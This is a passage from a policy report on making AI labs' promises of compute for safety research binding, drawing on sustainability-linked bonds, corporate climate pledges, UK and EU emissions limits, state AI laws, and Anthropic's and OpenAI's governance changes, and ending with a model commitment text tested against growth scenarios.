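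Investors also had reason to welcome the miss. On the day Enel confirmed the step-up, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond without the link, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. An analyst quoted there called the miss good for the market because it showed that targets can be ambitious. I agree that a target nobody ever misses is probably too easy, but lenders who earn more when a borrower misses its target have little reason to push the borrower to meet it.

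Lefournier (2023) argues that the weakness is structural because a sustainability-linked bond and an ordinary bond from the same issuer should have the same yield. The issuer therefore can't use the link to borrow much more cheaply, so it has little to gain from offering a large step-up. Lefournier concludes that a large step-up doesn't suit investors any better.

Issuers can also weaken a penalty through its timing. On a ten-year bond of €1 billion, a step-up of 25 basis points costs €2.5 million a year. Missing a target set for the end of year three therefore costs €17.5 million over the seven remaining years, while missing one set for the end of year nine costs only €2.5 million. The IFC, the World Bank's private-sector arm, points out that many bonds also let the issuer repay early, so it can avoid the remaining penalties after a miss.

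*Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) found that bonds with step-up penalties were more likely to have late target dates and early-repayment rights. Larger penalties went with later dates, and heavy emitters were more likely to use both late dates and early-repayment rights. These are correlations, but they are consistent with borrowers asking for easier terms elsewhere when they accept a bigger penalty. *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact* (Godemer) described the market as full of exit clauses and vague timelines. An issuer that can revise its target after the sale can avoid the penalty without repaying the bond early, so one can't judge a penalty by its size without also reading the clauses on changing the target.

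### Sizing a penalty for a lab

If a lab spends about $10 billion a quarter on compute, as Anthropic recently did, falling 5 percentage points short of its commitment would free about $500 million a quarter for other work. A penalty like Enel's, about $7 million a quarter, would be little more than 1% of that.

The payment should therefore at least equal the market price of the missing compute. It should go to safety research outside the lab, so that the lab's investors and lenders don't profit from the miss. The lab should also have to make up the compute. Otherwise, a lab with plenty of cash but too few chips would choose to pay the penalty instead of providing the compute. IPE reported a similar worry from an investor, who thought step-up payments might weaken issuers' motivation to hit their targets.

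If Lefournier is right, few labs are likely to volunteer for a penalty this large, because nobody pays them to accept it. A lab might agree if its rivals did the same, or if regulators or staff would not believe its promise without the penalty. A lab that refuses any payment can still accept the surcharge on make-up compute, which it owes only if it misses its commitment.

### Changing the terms

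An amendment clause requires the lab to give notice (say, 90 days), publish its reasons beside a comparison of the old and new terms, and obtain consent from someone outside its management. It also bars any change that would lower the floor for the current quarter or cancel compute the lab already owes. Changes that only restate the baseline, for example after a merger, follow the recalculation rules instead.

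Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 is the best recent example of a lab publicly weakening a promise. The original 2023 policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The revised policy, version 3.0, dropped the pause commitment and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

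Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some later safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

The critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable, but they objected that people had relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quoted Oliver Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The text had always allowed revision, and it contained an escape clause in case competitors did not match Anthropic's safeguards. GovAI noted that this clause was in a footnote and that Anthropic had broadened it in the second version. A lab that wants its promise to depend on what rivals do should say so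 in the same sentence as the promise.

Both critics still preferred revising the commitment openly to the alternatives. thezvi argued that announcing the change early showed more integrity than quietly breaking the commitment later. GovAI was rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. However, it said that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals at relatively low cost.

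Anthropic did well on the reasons part of the four-part clause and less well on the other three. Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The company has posted marked-up comparisons for several versions, but its version list shows none for 3.0, the largest rewrite.

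Outside consent would not require a new institution. Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers for its risk reports, and it could give the Trust the same power over a compute floor.

The first version of Anthropic's policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the effort that real adversaries would make, explaining that specific methods go out of date. The change may have been better science, but nobody outside the company can measure whether it meets the new standard. A resource commitment should therefore let a lab replace a number only with another number.

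In May 2025, the month its security standard first took effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threats in question did not require such protection. That may be right, but a company that changes a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion, even when its reasons are good. This is the reason for barring changes to the current period.

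### Ending the commitment

A lab should be able to withdraw, because labs are unlikely to sign a permanent commitment in an industry this unsettled. But it should have to announce the withdrawal and keep delivering the promised share of resources for a notice period of perhaps a year. The commitment should also renew automatically unless the lab decides to end it, so that it can't just disappear, as some companies' climate targets have.

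A year's notice protects a lot of compute at a fast-growing lab. If compute triples every year, the lab uses about twice as much in the notice year as in all previous years combined. A 20% share of that year's compute is therefore more than the safety team has received under the promise so far. Labs will resist a long notice period for the same reason, but six months would still be useful.

A lab that withdraws must still provide the compute it already owes. Otherwise, it could fall 15 points behind and then leave without making up the shortfall. Any compute still owed when the notice period ends should go to outside researchers. If the lab stops reporting without announcing anything, two missed reports should count as a withdrawal, and the notice period should start from the second.

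### Safety frameworks under state law

Clauses like these bind a lab only as far as somebody can enforce them. The closest thing to an enforcement channel today is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies in full to developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

Safety's share of compute isn't among the ten subjects the law requires a framework to cover. But a compute floor for alignment research probably fits the law's definition of a framework, which includes "organizational protocols" to reduce catastrophic risk. If a lab included a floor, missing it would be a failure to comply with its own framework, and only the state's attorney general could sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

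SB 53 would do less to stop a lab from lowering the floor. A lab that makes a material change must publish it with a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's consent. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If safety work is vaguely defined, almost any reported share could meet that test.

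The whistleblower provision may be the most useful. It bars a lab from punishing employees responsible for managing serious safety risks for telling the attorney general that the lab has violated the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers could only complain to executives or talk to reporters. If the 20% floor had been in an SB 53 framework, researchers in their position might have had legal protection, depending on whether their jobs fell within the law's definition.

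New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes nearly the same duties as California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act has no whistleblower protections, but it lets a state office write further rules.

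Suppose a lab missed its floor by 5 points in four successive quarters, and each miss counted as a separate violation in both states. It would owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, the diverted compute would be worth about $2 billion. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would matter far more than the fines.

A lab can also respond to legal force by keeping its stronger promises out of the enforceable document. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document a narrower and weaker version of the old one. For example, the older framework has OpenAI work with outside evaluators, while under the newer one OpenAI "may" seek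 their input. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. Anyone judging a resource commitment should check which document it is in.

### Securities filings

Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to move as soon as possible from the SB 53 framework to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings. Anthropic has already filed for a stock market listing, and OpenAI reportedly plans one for 2027 or sooner.

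A company that makes a materially false statement in a filing risks action by regulators and lawsuits from investors, which could cost it far more than $1 million. This works better for statements about the past, such as "safety research received 8% of our compute last year", than for promises, because a lab can describe next year's share as an intention and add warnings. Investors would also need to show that the false figure mattered to them financially, and some would have preferred the lab to spend less on safety. A filing can therefore make a reported share more trustworthy, but it can't force the lab to maintain that share.

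### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. It needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and in return it accepted conditions that are, in some respects, stronger than anything in SB 53. The nonprofit must approve certain changes in writing, including any change to the company's mission, and must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to the most important ones. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress. These conditions are close to the notice and outside consent that a compute floor needs.

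The agreements include a commitment that the company will provide the nonprofit with the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. But the clause contains no number, and the contract that fills in the details is not public. Not For Private Gain rated the commitment "potentially noncompliant" because there was no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

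Of 20 commitments, the September 2026 assessment rated five as compliant and three as potentially noncompliant. It could only presume compliance with eight others, because no public evidence settled the question, and the remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Critics of OpenAI wrote the assessment, but their ratings look fair on this point, since they gave the company the benefit of the doubt where evidence was missing. They also credited testimony that the nonprofit's safety committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, without pushback. That specific power, held by a named committee, was easier to confirm than a general duty to provide resources.

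| Channel | Could it carry a safety share today? | Who can act on a miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own policy | Yes | The lab's board | The board can change it |
| SB 53 framework | Yes, if the lab writes it in | California's attorney general | Small fines, and no consent needed for changes |
| RAISE framework | From 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Small fines |
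| Securities filing | Yes, for a share already delivered | Regulators and investors | Doesn't oblige the lab to maintain the share |
| OpenAI's agreements | Only with a new clause | The two attorneys general | The present resource clause has no number |
| Loan or bond | Yes, if lenders agree | Lenders, once the auditor reports | Penalties are usually small |

For most labs, the best arrangement available now is to put the promise in their SB 53 framework and report the share actually delivered in a securities filing. OpenAI could also add a floor to its agreements, so that it would need an outside party's consent to lower the figure.

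### The case against binding terms

The best argument against binding terms comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a personal essay, he argues that firm commitments are hard to get right in a fast-changing field, and that wrong ones do damage. Anthropic's policy pushed its security staff to focus on preventing theft of model weights, and he worries that they neglected many duller improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. A compute floor could likewise reserve chips that would reduce risk more if used elsewhere.

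He also thinks harsh consequences distort judgment. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He thinks binding terms also discourage ambitious commitments, and writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known people would treat it as fixed.

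The first objection applies less to a compute share than to a list of required safeguards. A share fixes how much the safety team gets but leaves it free to drop a poor project for a better one. The share can still be set at the wrong level, which is a reason to include a clause allowing amendments with outside consent. Karnofsky's own standard is that "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". A fair way to apply it is to have an independent body review the lab's reasons before a change takes effect.

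The distortion he describes came from a severe penalty that depended on an uncertain finding. A penalty for missing a compute floor can instead rise smoothly with the size of the shortfall, and an auditor can count most of what determines it. Labs would still be tempted to stretch the definition of safety work.

Karnofsky's evidence on softer commitments deserves more weight. He thinks Anthropic's old policy worked mostly because everyone there knew the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it. The policy led the company to build much stronger protection against people tricking its models into helping with weapons. But OpenAI had also declared its 20% commitment publicly, and executives still turned down the team's requests. Anthropic's policy had an officer responsible for carrying it out and written reports on the results, which may explain part of the difference.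 Commitments of chips are also harder to keep, because other teams want the same chips.

Penalties can discourage labs from making ambitious commitments, and there is no complete answer to this objection. The bond market pairs larger penalties with later deadlines, and OpenAI wrote a narrower framework for SB 53. Both suggest that companies promise less when breaking a promise has consequences. A drafter can limit the loss by separating the binding minimum from the goal. A lab that gives safety 6% of its compute today could bind itself to 6%, with penalties, and publish a goal of 12% with no penalty for missing it. If it reaches 12% and holds it for a year, the annual review can raise the binding minimum.

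## Which climate pledges held and which were diluted

Climate pledges range from limits written into law to company targets that managers can drop without telling anyone. Companies have often missed or dropped their voluntary targets. Legal limits have held up better, although for years some required very little.

### Company targets that ended in 2020

The best evidence on voluntary targets comes from companies whose deadlines have passed. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020, using the companies' own reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate disclosures. The average promised cut was about 24%.

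| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

Some of the 320 replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others probably saw that they were going to fail. Judging by the emissions they disclosed, 63% of those with absolute targets would have missed them. If that proportion held for all 320, about 28% of the companies missed their targets, not 8.5%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

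The failures drew little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of these acknowledged the miss. The press covered only three misses, by FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which the companies had acknowledged themselves. Missing a target had no significant effect on the 88 companies' share prices, environmental ratings, media sentiment or shareholder proposals. But ratings and media sentiment had improved when companies first announced these targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target without facing a significant penalty for missing it.

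Publicity may have hurt the companies that admitted failure. In the days around the news stories, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4% worse, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are too few to establish that the stories were the cause, but if they were, admitting failure exposed these companies to harm that others avoided by staying silent.

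Companies also dropped targets more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. A lab that faces a penalty for missing its safety floor, but none if it stops mentioning the floor, would have the same incentive.

The 61% success rate probably overstates how often voluntary targets succeed in general. Companies reported their own results, and those with 2020 targets already had better environmental records than other companies reporting to CDP.

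### Commitments that expired in 2024

SBTi, the charity that sets standards for company climate targets, has made some lapsed pledges visible. Companies that joined one of its campaigns promised to set a net-zero target and had 24 months to submit it. In March 2024, SBTi changed the status of 239 companies to "commitment removed" on its public dashboard, according to Trellis' *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024).

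These companies had not necessarily given up on climate goals. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to scope 3 challenges* reported that nearly 60% of them had nearer-term targets in place. Microsoft kept its 2030 goal. BSR's *1.5°C Targets*, which puts the number of removals at 284, says one common reason was that SBTi published its net-zero guidance only after the companies had committed to meet it.

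Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found that only 17 of the 239 companies that lost their listing had since had a net-zero target validated, though others may have been waiting for a decision.

The deadline worked well in one respect, because a company that did nothing automatically lost its status. But the promise was weak because it only committed the company to setting a target later. A lab's promise to "set a safety compute target within two years" would have the same weakness, since the lab's compute could grow ninefold before the target existed.

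### Microsoft and Google during the data centre boom

Microsoft and Google set their climate goals shortly before the AI boom, which has tested those goals much as growing compute would test a safety commitment.

In 2020 Microsoft promised to become carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. But its emissions rose 25% in its 2025 financial year, to 20 million tonnes (Day, *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*, 2026). That is nearly 58% above the 2020 level (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions*, 2026).

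Microsoft has kept its goal but has sometimes judged its progress by a different measure. In *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025), it called a 23.4% rise in emissions since 2020 "modest" compared with a 168% rise in energy use and 71% revenue growth. Emissions per dollar of revenue had fallen by 28%. But Microsoft had promised to deal with its total emissions, and it was defending its record as if its target were for emissions relative to growth.

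Part of the latest rise comes from stricter accounting. Microsoft paused its use of renewable energy certificates that didn't bring new clean power onto the grid, according to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). Its reported emissions from electricity rose from about 0.3 to 2.6 million tonnes (from nearly 2% to 13% of the total), which accounts for more than half of the year's increase. Electricity use grew by only 24%, so most of the jump must come from the accounting change or from dirtier power. Microsoft deserves some credit for a change that raised its own reported emissions.

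The pledge also depends on buying carbon removal. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that Microsoft staff told some developers in April 2026 that purchases were on hold. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* (2026) reported that Melanie Nakagawa, the company's sustainability chief, later said there had been "no change" in its interest. The deals Microsoft signed in 2025 should remove 45 million tonnes over 30 years, an average of 1.5 million a year. The pledge sets no yearly minimum for removals, so a pause does not breach it before 2030.

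In 2021, Google set an "ambition" to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030. By 2025 its emissions were 81% above the 2019 level, ESG Dive reported, so Google would have to cut them by 72% in five years to meet the goal. Its sustainability chief, Kate Brandt, now describes the goals as "intentionally aspirational" and says they are getting harder to reach (Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). Google also moved the pledge from a prominent web page to its environmental report, according to Notebookcheck.

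Google decides which emissions count towards its goal. It leaves out some purchases by its parent company, Alphabet, and deducts certificates that cover part of its suppliers' electricity. The Alphabet figures in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* add up to 18.8 million tonnes for 2025. Brandt wrote that 41 million tonnes is about three times the footprint Google uses for its goal, so that footprint is roughly 14 million tonnes, about a quarter less than Alphabet's total.

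Google and Microsoft both kept their commitments to match a share of their electricity use with clean energy, by buying more of it as they grew. Google bought enough renewable energy to match 100% of its annual electricity use for the ninth year running, although its use rose by 37%. Microsoft reached 100% in 2025.

The definition they met is generous, because a company can match coal power used at night with solar power bought at noon. Google also tracks how much of its electricity is carbon-free hour by hour on each local grid. By that measure, its share was about 65%, down from 66% the year before, and keeping it nearly level took about 35% more clean electricity. Microsoft has a similar hourly target for 2030 but is considering whether to delay or abandon it, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026).

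Outside accountants checked Alphabet's and Microsoft's 2025 emissions, but not whether the companies were on course to meet their climate goals. Ernst & Young gave limited assurance on Alphabet's figures and excluded progress against its ambitions. Deloitte's review for Microsoft (2026) excluded goals, progress and all earlier years.

### The UK's carbon budgets

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a carbon budget, a limit on the country's total emissions, for every five-year period. The government usually sets each budget about 12 years ahead, and Parliament has to approve it. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level and reports on progress every year. If ministers set a different level, they must explain why.

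The country met its first three budgets, the last two with plenty to spare (figures in millions of tonnes):

| Period | Budget | Emissions counted | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 36 |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 384 |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 391 |

The government may carry a surplus into the next period after consulting the committee, and this has caused repeated arguments. The government gave up the first surplus, which was small. In 2019 the committee advised it to give up the second as well, because that surplus came largely from the recession and accounting changes rather than climate policy. Ministers carried forward 88 million tonnes anyway, as a reserve in case the method of measuring emissions changed. The committee gave similar advice in 2024 about the third surplus, part of which came from the pandemic. Carrying all of it forward would loosen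 the 2023–2027 budget by a fifth.

The rule on amendments has had one serious test. When ministers set the fourth budget in 2011, they were divided over its cost and agreed to review it in 2014. By law they could amend it only if circumstances had changed significantly, and they had to get the committee's advice first. The committee found no such change, and the government left the budget unchanged.

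The Act provides no fine for missing a budget, but campaigners can go to court. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting future budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. But a government can weaken the policies behind a budget without changing the budget, as ministers did in 2023 when they postponed a ban on new petrol cars by five years. Parliament could also repeal the Act, and the Conservatives promised in 2025 to do so if they returned to power.

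### The EU's emissions cap

The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, covers power plants, heavy industry and some transport. Companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit, and a cap limits how many allowances governments issue. Companies can trade allowances, so the price shows how tight the cap is.

The first cap was far too loose. National governments decided how many allowances to issue before anyone had verified emissions data, and most were generous to their own industries. When the first verified figures came out in 2006, the price collapsed, and by the end of 2007 allowances were almost worthless. Companies couldn't carry unused allowances into the next period, so the surplus expired.

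The next surplus lasted much longer. The 2008 recession cut emissions, companies brought in cheap credits from abroad, and by 2013 they held about 2 billion spare allowances, more than a full year's emissions. That year the EU replaced the national limits with a single cap that fell by the same amount each year, initially 1.74% of a fixed reference amount. But with so many spare allowances, the price still dropped below €5 at times.

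Governments repaired the system in stages. They postponed the sale of 900 million allowances, then created a reserve that has withdrawn allowances automatically since 2019 whenever the surplus is too big. In 2023 they cancelled about 2.5 billion allowances held in the reserve. They raised the annual cut to 2.2% from 2021 and 4.3% from 2024. The price briefly reached €100 in 2023, although expensive gas and a tougher 2030 target also pushed it up.

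The system's enforcement is unusually strong. Accredited verifiers check each company's emissions every year. A company that hands in too few allowances pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for every tonne it is short, and still has to supply the missing allowances. Nearly all companies comply, and emissions from the power plants and factories the system covers are now about half their 2005 level.

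The repair was slow, though. The reserve started six years after the surplus peaked. If a lab's compute tripled every year, it would grow 729-fold in that time.

### Comparing the designs

The table scores each case from 0 to 2 on five features. A 2 means the design made dilution hard, a 1 means it left a large gap, and a 0 means it gave little or no protection. The scores are judgments, and another reader might score several of them a point higher or lower.

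| Case | Form | Baseline | Amendment rule | Verification | Penalty | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company targets for 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 61% met, 31% dropped |
| SBTi net-zero commitments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | At least 239 expired |
| Microsoft's 2030 goal | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Kept in name, emissions up |
| Google's 2030 goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Reworded, emissions up |
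| UK carbon budgets | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | First three met |
| EU emissions cap | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Held, after years of surplus |

Microsoft and Google get only 1 for form because they set one distant deadline with no binding limits before it. Microsoft gets 2 for baseline because "remove more than you emit" doesn't depend on a past year. The UK loses a point on amendments because ministers can carry a surplus forward against the committee's advice. The EU loses a point on baseline because its early caps were generous. The Kyoto surplus described earlier shows how much a generous baseline can weaken a legally binding limit.

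The company goals differ most clearly from the UK and EU limits in the amendments column. Managers could change or drop any of the company goals on their own authority, while the UK and EU needed legislators' approval to loosen a limit. Adding up the columns hides this difference because it weights all five features equally.

### Did strict designs cause the better results?

The UK and the EU may have kept their limits because they wanted to, and may have chosen strict designs for the same reason. The UK's Act passed with support from all the main parties. A government that expected to miss its limits would have had little reason to create an independent committee to report that it had missed them.

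Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for excess emissions by withdrawing. Under the protocol, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, much like the surcharge on missing compute suggested in the previous section. Canada was far above its limit when it gave the required year's notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the commitment period ended. A lab that withdraws should therefore still owe any missing compute, including for the period in which it leaves.

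Luck also helped, because the recession and the pandemic made emissions limits easier to meet. The EU's surplus shows how much of the early success required no effort.

Growth is a bigger problem for the comparison. The UK and EU limits applied to mature economies whose emissions were already falling, while Microsoft and Google set their goals before a boom, so the table can't separate the effect of weak design from the effect of fast growth. No statutory cap in it has faced anything like a yearly tripling. European data centres do buy power from plants under the EU cap, so their growth can't raise the total those plants are allowed to emit. But data centres use only a few per cent of the EU's electricity, so their growth has been only a mild test of the cap.

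Six cases is also a very small sample, and whoever scores them already knows how they turned out. Changes within a single system are better evidence because the governments stay mostly the same. The EU's cap began to bind much more tightly after it gained a mechanism for removing surplus allowances, even if gas prices contributed. The audit experiment in Gujarat is stronger evidence than either because plants were assigned to the stricter system at random, but it tested only how governments organise and pay for audits.

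### What carries over to labs

Almost a third of the companies with 2020 targets stopped reporting on them, and neither investors nor the press reacted. Of the findings on climate pledges, this one applies best to labs, because it doesn't depend on whether a promise sets a maximum or a minimum. Jiang and colleagues propose fixed announcement dates, like those for company earnings. A lab's auditor should publish the result on such a date whether or not the lab met its floor, so that a lab that missed couldn't get better publicity by staying quiet.

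Labs can also copy the UK's practice of having an adviser give its advice publicly before ministers decide. The committee cannot stop ministers, and they overruled it on part of the 2013–2017 surplus, but they had to do so with its objections on the public record. A lab unwilling to give an outside body a veto over changes to its safety floor could at least agree to publish that body's advice before deciding.

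The UK and EU both spent years arguing over surpluses that came partly from luck. Their experience also supports giving a lab no credit for exceeding its safety floor.

The renewable energy promises are the closest match for a safety share. Google and Microsoft kept buying enough renewable energy to cover 100% of their electricity use as it grew rapidly, which suggests that a company can sustain a percentage through a boom. But a safety share will be harder to protect, because safety research competes with a lab's products for chips, and clean power doesn't compete with products in the same way. Google's figure is also 100% by one definition and 65% by another, so even when a company keeps its percentage, dilution is likely to appear in how the percentage is defined.

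## A model commitment, tested against growth and reclassification

The commitment below is an invented example that combines all these choices in one short text. No lab appears to have signed anything like it. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work in its September 2026 analysis of its own compute, but only as an example.

### The text

1. *Unit.* The company counts compute in H100-equivalent hours, using the ratios in Schedule A.
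2. *Share.* Every quarter, it gives safety research at least 20% of its total compute.
3. *Total.* Total compute covers every chip the company or its corporate group pays for to develop or run its AI models, and any other chip doing its research. It includes idle chips from 30 days after delivery.
4. *Ratchet.* Safety research never receives less than the largest average amount that clause 2 required in any earlier quarter, up to 40% of current total compute.
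5. *Safety research.* Only the activities in Schedule B count. Work that also improves capabilities does not. The company publishes at least four fifths of the work, measured by compute.
6. *Delivery.* In every two-week period, safety research receives at least 10% of total compute, with the same priority and mix of chips as other research.
7. *Recalculation.* Chips from a merger count from the day it closes. If the company sells over 5% of its total compute within a year and stops using it, the ratchet falls in proportion. If a definition or ratio changes, the company converts the percentage so that safety research keeps the same compute.
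8. *Audit.* An independent auditor checks the total, the classification and the amount delivered, and publishes the result within 45 days of each quarter's end.
9. *Shortfall.* The company repays each missing percentage point with 1.25 points within two quarters.
10. *Changes.* The company may change these terms after 90 days' public notice, with the consent of the outside body named in Schedule C. It may withdraw after twelve months' notice. Neither affects the current quarter or compute already owed.

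### Why each clause is there

The chips allocated to safety and the lab's total have to be counted in the same unit. Schedule A could use Epoch AI's ratios, which compare chips by their rated 8-bit operations per second. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion and Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s.

The commitment is a share of compute because a fixed amount would fall to a third of its previous share each time the lab's total compute tripled. The 20% figure makes the commitment easy to compare with OpenAI's 2023 pledge, but it is a lot to ask. Anthropic's safety work was measured at 6% of its research compute, which is probably less than 4% of its total compute, so a similar lab might start at 5% and lower the cap in the ratchet clause to 10%.

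The share clause doesn't specify where the chips come from, but that may matter less than one would expect. In Gan's model, a schedule that took safety compute early and only from customers came within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cut capability research.

The total includes all compute because a lab can shrink "research compute" by renaming it. Cloud companies sell access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from their own data centres. Anthropic pays for the chips behind those sales, but OpenAI did not, at least before 2026. On that basis, a commitment covering compute the lab "pays for" would count those chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that this cloud compute is roughly 10% of Anthropic's total and up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. The same percentage would therefore be slightly stricter for Anthropic.

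The ratchet protects the safety team's chips when the lab's total compute falls, which is when other teams will want them most. The cap starts to matter once the lab has lost half its compute.

Schedule B might list alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, and research on how to monitor AI agents. The cost of running the monitors belongs in a separate promise about coverage. Such a promise looks feasible, since Anthropic reported 100% coverage of its agents' actions in August 2026, according to a Korean summary of the company's measurements (박정환, 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*).

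The delivery clause responds to what reportedly happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had no schedule and old hardware.

The recalculation clause counts chips from a merger, whatever the size of the deal. The 5% threshold applies only to sales, because a sale lowers the floor. WBCSD pointed out that SBTi's 5% threshold did not specify the level at which it applied, so the clause specifies 5% of total compute. Small sales are added together over the year. In an indicative poll recorded by GHG Protocol (2025), a majority of the working group wanted a similar approach for all kinds of trigger.

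An auditor of a compute share must be free to publish the percentage and whether the lab met its floor. The auditor must also be free to disclose whether the findings depend on evidence the lab redacted, a right METR kept for its findings about Anthropic. The auditor can test the classification by rerunning the lab's classifier on a random sample of jobs, which 박정환 lists among the requirements for outside verification.

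The 45-day deadline is much shorter than its climate equivalent. SBTi gives companies 12 months after a target period ends to complete their assessment, according to Beveridge & Diamond, and a lab could triple in size in that time.

Labs may soon have auditors who could do this. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Anthropic also plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor figures such as its compute allocation.

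The surcharge in the shortfall clause stops a lab from borrowing its safety team's chips without penalty. The last clause requires outside consent because the climate limits that held were the ones managers or ministers could not loosen alone. The lab should also keep every old version of the commitment online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a good example, preserving the original wording, start date and target date of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed.

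### Six events

A hypothetical lab has 100,000 H100s and uses 70,000 for research and 30,000 to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about as much compute at the end of 2023, with 103,000 H100-equivalents.

The model clause has two alternatives. The first, a fixed amount, is a promise to give safety work "20% of the compute we hold today", which resembles OpenAI's 2023 wording. The second, a plain share, is a promise of "20% of our compute" without defining its terms.

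The table shows how many H100-equivalents each wording guarantees to safety, and what share of the lab's total that is. Each event starts from the lab's position at signing. For the plain share, the higher figure counts all compute, and the lower one is for a lab that counts only research compute, counts chips instead of computing power, and leaves out companies it has bought.

| Event | Lab's total | Model clause | Fixed amount | Plain share | Where the model clause is weak |
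|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (at signing) | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) | 14,000–20,000 (14–20%) | Probably far more than labs give now |
| Compute triples | 300,000 | 60,000 (20%) | 20,000 (6.7%) | 42,000–60,000 (14–20%) | The team may lack the staff to use it |
| Lab relabels half its research as internal use | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) | 7,000–20,000 (7–20%) | No obvious weakness |
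| Lab buys a rival 40% its size | 140,000 | 28,000 (20%) | 20,000 (14.3%) | 14,000–28,000 (10–20%) | The two labs' combined safety compute can fall |
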